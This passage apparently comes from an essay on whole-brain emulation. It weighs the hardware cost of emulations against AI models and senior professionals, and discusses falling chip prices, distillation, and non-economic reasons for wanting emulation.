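They estimate that a real-time emulation with five electrical compartments per neuron would have to hold 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes of synaptic data in memory. With various reductions, that might take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting 20,000 chips, a middle value, at $2 per chip per hour would cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation ran at one to five times human speed, each hour of human-equivalent work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading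 AI model.

The sceptics also expect the gap to last. The brain evolved under tight limits on energy and space, with only cells as building material, and much of its activity serves the body. A faithful copy would keep these inefficiencies, but engineers can leave them out of a purpose-built system.

The cost estimate could be wrong by a large factor, because it depends on a level of detail that nobody has shown to be right. Hardware will also get cheaper. To reach $200 an hour at human speed, the price would have to fall 200-fold, which would take about 19 years if it halved every two and a half years. Neither point does much to strengthen the case for using emulations as workers, since cheaper chips would make AI cheaper too.

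Another reply is that developers could train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, a technique called distillation. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s suggests that the smaller network might need far less computing power. Training a network to reproduce a person's responses over a few seconds might be fairly easy, but reproducing how the person's beliefs and memories change over years would be much harder, and the result might no longer meet the definition of an emulation.

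Most people who want brain emulation want it for something other than cheap labour. A language model is no substitute for someone hoping to survive the death of their body, or for a scientist studying how a particular brain stores memories. Some writers on AI safety also hope that emulated people would be more trustworthy than AI because they would start with human motives, but that depends on a very accurate copy. Drugs and small genetic differences can change how people learn and feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses might gradually stop behaving like the person it came from.
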